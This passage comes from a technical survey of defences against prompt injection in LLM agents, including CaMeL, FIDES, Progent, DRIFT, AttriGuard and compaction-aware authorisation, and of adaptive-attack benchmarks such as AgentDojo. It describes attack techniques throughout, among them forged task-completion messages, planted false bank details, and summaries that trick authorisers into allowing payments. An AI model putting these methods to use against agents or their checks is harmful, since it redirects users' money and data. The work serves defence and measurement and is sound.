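The gates did improve role perception. Role probes identified tool output more accurately in the gated gpt-oss-20b and assigned injected text a lower "user" probability. These results fit the role-confusion account, but the same training could have blocked the attacks and changed the probe readings through separate mechanisms.

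### The tool-completion attack

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed around the tool-completion attack. In this attack, a tool result implies that the agent has finished the user's task and that the user is satisfied, then moves to a related subject and gives a new instruction. The model doesn't have to choose between the two instructions because the first appears to be complete.

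In tests from 2025, this worked on GPT-4o in 91.4 per cent of cases and on o3-mini in 99.4 per cent. The instruction was only to print a harmless word, so the rates could be much lower for an instruction to make a payment. A similar technique rarely worked when Yang and colleagues later tried it on ChatGPT 5.3.

Context-aware hierarchical learning extends ISE with two steps before the text enters the main network. The first summarises each section of the prompt using attention only within that section, so a tool result can't affect the summary of the user's request. The second lets the summaries interact. The network then adds the result and ISE's role embedding to the ordinary token embeddings. The method increases the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.67 per cent and makes the model 3.9 per cent slower.

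The researchers trained each architecture twice, once on clean examples and once with attacks included.

| Architecture | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, training with attacks | Answer quality, clean training | Answer quality, training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters only | 56.7% | 4.3% | 72.1 | 75.8 |
| ISE | 57.5% | 3.2% | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| Context-aware hierarchical learning | 44.9% | 1.3% | 77.1 | 81.4 |

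Training on examples of the attack made far more difference than changing the architecture. It cut the attack's success rate against the model with plain delimiters from 56.7 to 4.3 per cent, while the new architecture without attack examples only reduced it to 44.9. When training included attack examples, 5 of 372 attacks succeeded against the best architecture and 16 against the worst. Ma and colleagues argue that the results without attack examples deserve more weight, because nobody can list every future attack in advance. By that standard, the new architecture helps but leaves the model vulnerable to the attack that motivated it.

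### Whether training teaches a boundary or a list of attacks

SecPO provides the strongest evidence that training can teach a general boundary between instructions and data. Its training examples were short instruction-following tasks with no tools, yet they reduced attack success on 1,838 DTaP agent cases from 50.8 to 7.6 per cent and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 65.8 to 74.5 per cent. Injections that closely resembled the user's own task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis when the user had asked for a diagnosis, succeeded in 12.3 per cent of cases, compared with 58.8 per cent for the original model.

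The model also resisted instructions written on images, although its training used only text. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts per case never succeeded against it, but had success rates of 77 to 100 per cent against the original and Meta-SecAlign versions. A model that had only memorised attack phrases would be unlikely to do this. The other test attacks are weaker evidence of generality, because two of the three used a language model to search for better wording, much as the training attacks did.

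SecAlign stopped nearly every attack its developers tried, but no longer did so once attackers adapted. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B with injections that wait for a later user message before taking effect. None worked at once, but 11.8 per cent succeeded when the user sent that message. By then the harmful instruction was in the conversation history, and the newest message was a harmless one from the real user. Single-turn training had not included this combination. The paper's remedy is 1,200 more training pairs built around this pattern.

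Ye and colleagues make a similar argument about commercial models. The newest ones mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently because they have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. This blocks one kind of forgery without teaching the model to rely on the tag, and it may make the model doubt its own genuine reasoning.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way without enforcing a separation. Such a model can't reliably recover where text came from, untrusted text enters the calculations that select its actions, and a finite set of training examples can't guarantee the same behaviour for unlimited rewordings. Rotated embeddings and attention gates address the first problem by supplying the source,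 but the untrusted text still enters the calculations. The proof doesn't rule out reducing the success rate of attacks to a very low level.

The SecPO results suggest that training teaches a model more than a list of known phrases. The training also raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. That may be enough to protect an agent that summarises newsletters, but it will do little to deter someone trying to redirect a large payment.

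The attacks that still worked against SecPO often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed what the user had asked for, so a user who saw only the result would have noticed nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to rely more on persuasion and false information, such as an invented bug report that leads an agent to install a harmful package without being told to.

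The passage worded as a payment notice on the supplier's page could work in the same way. Preference training can teach the invoice agent to ignore an order to pay a different account, but if the page states that the supplier's account has changed, the agent could ignore every instruction on the page and still pay the wrong account.

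## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text

Several designs assume that a planted passage will sometimes mislead the model, so they use ordinary software to restrict which tools the agent can call after reading untrusted text and which values it can put into those calls.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and shows the privileged model only the variables' names.

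In the invoice case, the privileged model would request the supplier's page, which the harness stores as $page. It would then have the quarantined model find the payment terms in $page and store them as $terms. It would get $account and $amount from the invoice in the same way. It would then call the payment tool with those names, and the harness would fill in the values. The planted passage reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make a payment or add a step to the plan.

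The passage can still change a value. If the privileged model asks for the supplier's current account and supplies both the page and the invoice, the quarantined model may return the attacker's number. The privileged model then passes the number on without seeing it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can have the document sent elsewhere without changing the plan.

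### CaMeL and the source of each value

The same researchers built CaMeL (2025) to fix the flaw. It keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before anything reads the data. For the invoice agent, the program might look like this, with invented function names:

```
page    = fetch_page(supplier_site)
days    = ask_quarantined("Days allowed for payment?", page, int)
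invoice = open_invoice()
account = ask_quarantined("Account number?", invoice, str)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Total due?", invoice, float)
pay(account, amount, due_in=days)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, a capability lists the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call.

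In this program, the planted passage can falsify the number of days but can't affect the account number, because no line uses the page to find the account. A forged invoice could still supply a false account. To prevent that, the company could write a policy requiring the account to come from its own supplier register. The interpreter would then detect that the number came from an emailed invoice, and would block the payment or ask the employee. If the program looked up the account in the register instead, the interpreter would allow the payment without asking.

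The CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that somebody has to write and maintain these policies. It also warns of user fatigue, in which people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. The design also helps privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the tool output, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

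CaMeL's main drawback is inflexibility. A program can branch on a value, but only in ways the privileged model anticipated. An agent repairing software often has to read an error message before deciding what to try, so a plan written in advance is of little use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about 20 per cent fewer ordinary tasks and used about five times as many tokens.

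Those measurements used models from 2024 and 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, describes CaMeL's loss in task performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning can't remove the loss on tasks where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a set of related designs that openly make the same trade, gaining security by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

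### Information-flow labels

FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose its next step as it goes. It gives all data an integrity label, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The harness checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. Another lets the agent send a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

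These rules are very restrictive on their own, because reading one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every later payment. FIDES therefore puts a tool result in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would change the context's label. A quarantined model can then answer questions about the variable in a fixed format.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no. That answer comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, so a policy can let the planner read it and still act. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could make the agent create a false event, but couldn't make it send an email.

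The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policies, no variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, because its planner could still open an untrusted variable and act on it. No injections succeeded against any planner once policies were on, although the benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three against FIDES before the researchers checked them by hand. The labels also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields attackers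 will use.

Many of the failed banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies block by design. In about 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks, the right tool calls depend on what earlier calls return. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

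FIDES controls only the direct movement of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the confidential data that guided those choices.

### Permissions derived from the user's request

CaMeL and FIDES change how the agent works, but an authoriser can also be added between an existing agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an authoriser whose policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that allows a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. The authoriser blocks any call that no rule allows.

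A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas exactly, tests this condition. Changes that narrow the policy take effect automatically, and any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. An injection may fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't add a permission without approval.

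In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice asks for a summary on Slack, so the agent needs an expansion of its policy to use Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. A later email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. Allowing this would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

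With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone lowered it to 2.5 per cent, and human review of the policies lowered it to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would rarely have been interrupted. On Agent Security Bench, where attackers add their own tools, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

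DRIFT also starts from the request, but it plans a sequence of tool calls and writes a checklist for their arguments. The agent may depart from the plan to read something, but if it departs to change data or contact a third party, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. DRIFT asks the user about calls that do not fit. Before the agent stores a tool result, another model removes any instructions in it that conflict with the request.

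Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The fixed plan cut the attack success rate from 30.7 to 2.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.6 to 43.2 per cent. Allowing departures from the plan raised task completion to 58.5 per cent and attack success to 5.4 per cent. Also removing injected instructions lowered attack success to 1.4 per cent and task completion to 57.3 per cent.

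The table shows their comparison with other designs on the same model. The researchers counted tokens in runs without attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 48.3% | 0.82 million |
| Remove tools the request doesn't need | 7.6% | 50.4% | 0.49 million |
| Progent | 9.4% | 45.6% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 1.4% | 50.9% | 2.37 million |
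| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.4% | 6.09 million |

Removing unneeded tools requires the fewest resources and stops about three quarters of the attacks. Progent did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, possibly because it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o they used. In two adaptive tests of DRIFT, attack success rose only to about 2 per cent. But DRIFT relies on a model to judge the user's intent, so it lacks Progent's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval.

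The invoice agent is a hard case for both. The employee's request doesn't mention an account number, so a policy based on the request can limit the agent to one payment but can't restrict which account receives it. A payment to the attacker's account would satisfy that policy. Preventing this requires either that the employee state the account or that a fixed rule check the account against the supplier register.

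### How a summary can become the request

An authoriser of this kind relies on the request being in the user's own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that compaction can break that assumption. The summary then misleads the component that is supposed to check the agent, whereas in Dabirsiaghi's earlier tests forged approvals in summaries misled the agent itself.

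Progent reads the request from the latest user message. It normally writes one policy per session, but a policy based on the first request is of little use for the next. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request because, in their tests of two-task sessions, agents completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way and in 7 of 60 with a fixed policy.

They then recorded that two coding agents added the summary to the history as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. An authoriser looking for the latest request would find the summary, which a model wrote from everything in the session, including web pages and emails.

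In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent writes a new policy from the summary, and that policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

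The summary's effect on the policy depended on its position. As a user message, it expanded the policy in 21 of 30 cases and added the attacker's account to it in 16. When the same kind of summary was a tool result, it changed none of 28 policies. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without an authoriser.

Stronger models write safer summaries of text that contains injected instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged false information that contained no instruction.

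To test this, the researchers had a user give the agent their landlord's account number and ask what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as a plain fact. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The table shows how often the new policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

| Model writing the policy | Policy based on the summary | Policy based on the user's words |
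|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

When the notice contained an instruction instead, no policy based on the summary allowed the payment. The percentages in the table are for permissions, which an agent doesn't always use. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the agent, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary helps, but not enough. A policy can then include the number only by a lucky guess. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, so for a 2,000-character policy and an account number with 18 random digits, the chance is at most 4 million in 10¹⁸, or four in a trillion. In line with this, none of the policies written from 918 summaries that omitted the attacker's details contained those details.

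A policy that doesn't restrict the recipient can still allow a payment to the attacker. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that had dropped the account, 78 allowed the payment this way. When the researchers ran an agent under policies that allowed the attacker's call in this way, it completed the call in 26 of 80 episodes, each time after rereading the poisoned item.

### The text-only bound

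Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Their theorem covers any system that is text-only, meaning that nothing except the wording shows who wrote each part of its input. Let P(L) be the distribution of the input when a legitimate source wrote a certain record, such as a notice of new bank details, and P(A) the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p(L) and p(A) be the probabilities that the system admits the account number in the record. Then

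p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV(P(L), P(A))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. A counterfactual test uses the same measure to compare outputs. The system's decision depends only on the text and perhaps some random choices, so each distribution of text determines a probability that the system admits the account. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance.

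Suppose forged and legitimate notices differ by 0.1 in total variation, and the system admits 90 per cent of the legitimate ones. The two admission rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the system admits at least 80 per cent of the forgeries. To admit no more than 10 per cent of forgeries, it can admit at most 20 per cent of legitimate notices. If the attacker copies the real format and style perfectly, the distance is zero and the system must admit both kinds at the same rate.

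A better prompt, a stronger model or a new detector can get closer to this limit but can't go beyond it. A text-only system can reach the limit, but only with exact knowledge of both distributions, which a developer won't have.

The theorem also explains why models catch injected instructions more easily than injected facts. A supplier has no reason to tell an AI agent what to do, so a notice that does so is easy to distinguish from a genuine one. A forged change of bank details can match a genuine one in everything but the account number, with or without compaction, so the company has to confirm it outside the text, for example with a signed notice or a call to a phone number already on file.

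### Authenticating the user's words

To address this, the researchers give the agent and the authoriser different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the authoriser uses only what the user wrote. A component they call the witnessed-request gate controls the authoriser's input.

1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.
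2. At compaction, trusted code copies every authenticated message word for word and computes another code over the complete list, in order.
3. Before Progent writes a new policy, the gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages.
4. The gate passes those messages to the model that writes the policy. If any check fails, the policy allows no tool calls at all.

Each check blocks a different attack. The codes on individual messages prevent an attacker from inserting a forged message. The code over the list prevents them from replaying an old request, and the count prevents them from leaving out a later message in which the user cancelled a payment. An attacker can still stop the agent from working by making a check fail, but can't shape the policy.

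The table shows what happened in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, depending on what the policy was based on and what the agent read.

| Policy based on | Agent reads | Policies allowing the attacker's details | Attacker's actions completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest real message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
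| Gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full history | 8 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate, no attack succeeded in the 40 episodes where the agent read the summary, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. One attack succeeded when the agent worked from the user's messages alone, but it had also succeeded before compaction. Policies still allowed the attacker's details only when the user's own request had not specified the recipient.

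Moving the summary into a tool result also stopped every attack in this test, with almost no drop in completed tasks. The gate has the advantage of keeping the user's earlier messages. In the rent example, the user's latest message asks only for the rent to be paid, so a policy based on that message alone doesn't restrict who gets paid. With the gate, the policy also reflects the landlord's account, which the user gave earlier, and it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

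Fei and colleagues also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, for example by splicing and reordering messages. In 608 trials, none of these attacks got attacker-supplied text into the authoriser's input. The checks take less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of the idea. Since 15 October 2026, the component of Codex that reviews risky actions has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's. The researchers built a filter on the same principle. It worked as well as the gate while all the records stayed inside one program, but failed when they passed through a file the agent could edit. A harness that stores user messages where the agent can't write doesn't need the authentication codes.

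The gate has so far run only on replayed benchmark sessions. It also doesn't cover Progent's permission updates during a task, which can use tool results. In 8 of 80 rent sessions, such an update added permission to pay the attacker's account even before compaction. Systems that don't take permissions from the latest message were less affected by compaction. CaMeL carried out the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking episodes, and DRIFT's permissions grew in 1 of 20.

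### Re-running a step to see what caused a call

A harness can also run a counterfactual test before each tool call to check whether the agent would have made the call without the influence of untrusted text.

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, runs the model a second time whenever it proposes a tool call. The second run keeps the user's request and all the agent's past actions, but replaces the tool output with a weakened version. Deleting the output entirely would also remove facts the agent needs, so a language model rewrites it in up to three ways:

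- It turns structured data, such as JSON, into ordinary sentences.
- It changes commands into reports, so that an order to email a file becomes a remark that the text asks for this.
- It weakens claims that an action is necessary, so that a payment the text calls required becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the second run calls the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. If the second run doesn't call that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent of a possible injection. The agent still works from the original tool output, so the rewriting doesn't damage the details in its calls.

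Across four models, no fixed attack succeeded. The agents completed about 3 per cent fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attackers who knew the defence and could optimise against it succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 per cent for the other defences in that test. He et al. excluded 62 of 944 attack cases because those attacks affected only the agent's text, or because the user had made the decision depend on a document that the attacker could edit.

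*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for influence that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent may read a poisoned email early on and act on it much later. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and tries four versions of the next step, varying the user's request and the tool content, without carrying out any actions. It compares the results over several neighbouring steps. If the planned action depends on the untrusted content, AgentSentry removes the instructions from that content, revises the action and lets the task continue.

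In tests of AgentSentry on AgentDojo with three models and three kinds of attack, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1 per cent of user tasks while under attack. AgentSentry raised a false alarm in 2.06 to 5.15 per cent of cases without an attack. The computation it needs grows with the number of tool results, since each one can require up to four extra runs of the model.

Both methods are better at catching commands than false facts. If the supplier's page simply gives a new account number, AttriGuard's rewriting is designed to keep the number. The agent could then choose the same account in both runs, and AttriGuard would approve the payment.

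### What remains exposed

All these designs concentrate on tool calls, so an attacker who only wants to change what the agent tells the user has much more freedom. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent would send that summary as planned, without breaking any tool policy. An injection could similarly make a travel-booking agent recommend a particular hotel. DRIFT's filter might remove an instruction to do that, but it probably wouldn't remove a false review.

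An attacker can also influence a choice among permitted actions. If a user asks an agent to buy the best printer under a certain price, the agent needs permission to buy any of several printers. If a seller gets the agent to favour a poor one, the agent is still acting within that permission. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent such attacks.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how a benchmark can miss this kind of harm. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checks let through none of the attacks the benchmark counted. But injections still redirected some payments to payees the user already knew, and the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks. In nine cases on office tasks, an agent running a Llama model deleted things on an attacker's instructions. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card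 numbers to an address the user had named in the request, because no policy forbade it.

For the invoice agent, a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register would stop the attack in the supplier's page. It would not stop one real supplier from getting the agent to pay it money owed to another, so the rule should also tie each invoice to a particular supplier and amount. When an employee has to approve an exception, CaMeL's record of sources can help. An account number alone is hard to judge, but the employee is more likely to stop the payment if the request also shows that the number came from a web page and doesn't match the register.

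## Measuring how well the whole agent resists attack

The company that runs the invoice agent may have a filter, a model trained to ignore injections and an authoriser that checks payments, but it can't work out how secure the agent is from the published results for each part. Two defences that each stop nine attacks in ten may stop the same nine, and nobody has tested them with this company's tools and suppliers. The company has to attack the assembled agent, with its real settings and a dummy payment tool, and count how many attacks succeed.

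### Designing the test

An agent with an attack success rate of 5 per cent can be safe or dangerous, depending on the test setup.

| Choice | Why it matters | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | An attacker who knows the request or the defence can tailor the text | Knows the defences but not the employee's exact words |
| Number of tries | More tries find more weaknesses | Up to 100 versions of a page, with rates after 1, 10 and 100 |
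| Channel | A defence may cover one route and miss another | Supplier page, invoice, email and stored memory, each tested alone |
| Harm counted | Some harms involve no forbidden tool call | Wrong payee, leaked invoice, false report to the employee |
| Usefulness without attack | An agent that does nothing resists everything | Share of ordinary invoices paid correctly |
| Clean arm | Agents make harmful mistakes without an attacker | The same tasks and pages with the injection removed |

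Researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the defence from one who refines an attack by trying it repeatedly on the target. Attackers of the second kind also differ in what they know beforehand and what they learn from each try. The attacker in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) knows the user's task and can read the agent's tool calls and visible replies after every failure. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is told neither the user's request nor the defence, and learns only how often each injection succeeds.

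The choice of channel to test can reverse a conclusion about whether a model has become more resistant to injection. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on the model's safety tests. Training early versions of the model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A test that used only tool results would have recorded an improvement. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time.

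The clean arm gives the baseline rate of harm to subtract from the rate under attack. If the agent pays a wrong account in 2 per cent of clean runs and 5 per cent of attacked ones, the injection accounts for about three percentage points. An arm with no defence is equally necessary. In the AutoDojo tests, a standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases, so even a useless filter in front of that model would have appeared effective.

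A low attack success rate can also mean that the model cannot do what the attacker wants. To check this, Damianakis and Psounis gave one target model each of the attacker's tasks 50 times as an ordinary user request. The share of tasks it completed at least once is a rough ceiling on the attack success rate. The tester should also confirm from the logs that each injection reached the model.

Evaluations should measure an agent's usefulness both with and without an attack. He et al. tested the detector PromptGuard with Qwen3-4B against an attack that forges conversation turns. The attack succeeded in 0.24 per cent of cases. The agent completed 64 per cent of its tasks without an attack, slightly more than it did with no defence, but only 16 per cent under attack, because PromptGuard discards the whole of any tool result it flags.

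### AgentDojo and its successors

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024, and most papers that propose a defence report results on it. It simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and attacker's tasks, such as sending money elsewhere. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's task. AgentDojo puts the injection in a field that the agent will read, runs the full tool loop, and uses a program to check which of the two tasks the agent carried out.

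The version of AgentDojo that recent studies use has 949 cases: 144 in banking, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 560 in office work. The office cases make up 59 per cent of the total and are the hardest to attack, so leaving them out raises the attack success rate. AgentDojo's standard attack presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded in 10.4 per cent of all cases, but in 24.6 per cent when Damianakis and Psounis left out office work. Ma and colleagues also leave out office work, so their percentages can't be compared with results for the full benchmark.

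Later benchmarks changed the tasks, the scoring or the attacker.

| Benchmark | Main change |
|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Ten application areas, with attackers who can add tools of their own |
| AgentDyn | Open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan |
| DTaP | More than 50 simulated services in 14 fields, modelled on products such as PayPal |
| IPI Arena | Scenarios from a public competition, which also score whether the agent hides the attack |
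| AutoDojo | New injections written for the particular agent and defence under test |

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks by recognising their wording. Researchers ran into this problem years earlier with image classifiers. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Anthropic similarly warns in the Opus 5.5 system card that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

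Milad Nasr and colleagues applied the lesson to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, posted in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The rate was at least 95 per cent for spotlighting (marking untrusted text), repeating the user's request after tool output, and Meta-SecAlign.

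These results describe a worst case, in which the attacker has a large budget, knows the defence and sometimes has the model's weights. Ma and colleagues add that tests that rely on people are hard to repeat. AutoDojo replaces the human attackers with a language model, which reads a ranked list of earlier injections and their scores, proposes reasons they failed and writes a new one. The attacking model gets six rounds. Each injection has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker plants one text without knowing who will read it.

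The table shows attack success rates for defences around GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo's standard attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (checks tool calls against a plan) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The search did not make attacks against Progent more successful. CaMeL was again the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. The two detectors in the table reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

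Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the examples the search started with. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the standard attack, especially where the standard attack already worked well, so a tester should run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests into those that state everything, those that state the action but leave details to be read from a file, and those that leave even the action to outside text. With ProtectAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded on 3.9, 6.3 and 20.8 per cent of these respectively. An average over all three groups would not describe the invoice agent's risk. Its request belongs to the middle group, because the employee asks for a payment but leaves the account and amount to the invoice.

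These are old models, and adaptive attacks have found far fewer weaknesses in some newer ones. Damianakis and Psounis ran several attackers on two current models. Other researchers had trained one of these attackers, Climbing the Hill, by reinforcement learning. Another, AutoPI, needs no training and can either try each of 132 known ways to construct an injection or repeatedly rewrite AgentDojo's standard injection.

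| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack, one try | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Climbing the Hill, 41 tries on Qwen and 100 on Claude | 84.1% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, all known constructions, up to 529 tries | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard attack, up to 601 tries | 68.2% | 6.2% |

On Claude Haiku 5.5, hundreds of AutoPI attempts succeeded in six of 97 cases, two more than a single attempt with the standard attack text. This is evidence that the model resists injection, although a mid-sized open model wrote AutoPI's injections and a stronger one might have succeeded more often. On Qwen3.6-35B, the standard attack text missed most of the weaknesses that AutoPI found.

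A developer therefore can't tell from a low score on fixed attacks which kind of model the agent has. *PISmith* (2026) reports an extreme case: every fixed attack failed against GPT-5-nano, but a trained attacker reached a 95 per cent success rate. Part of that gap may come from extra tries, because the study also scores trained attackers over ten attempts.

### When thousands of successes repeat one attack

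Developers also use successful test attacks as training data. He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more of these attacks is more useful, comparing two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

The researchers trained copies of two small models on each collection and attacked the trained models in three new ways. They also built a third attacker, PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward for a working injection that uses a new strategy. The table shows the highest of the three success rates, out of 40 AgentDojo cases.

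| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
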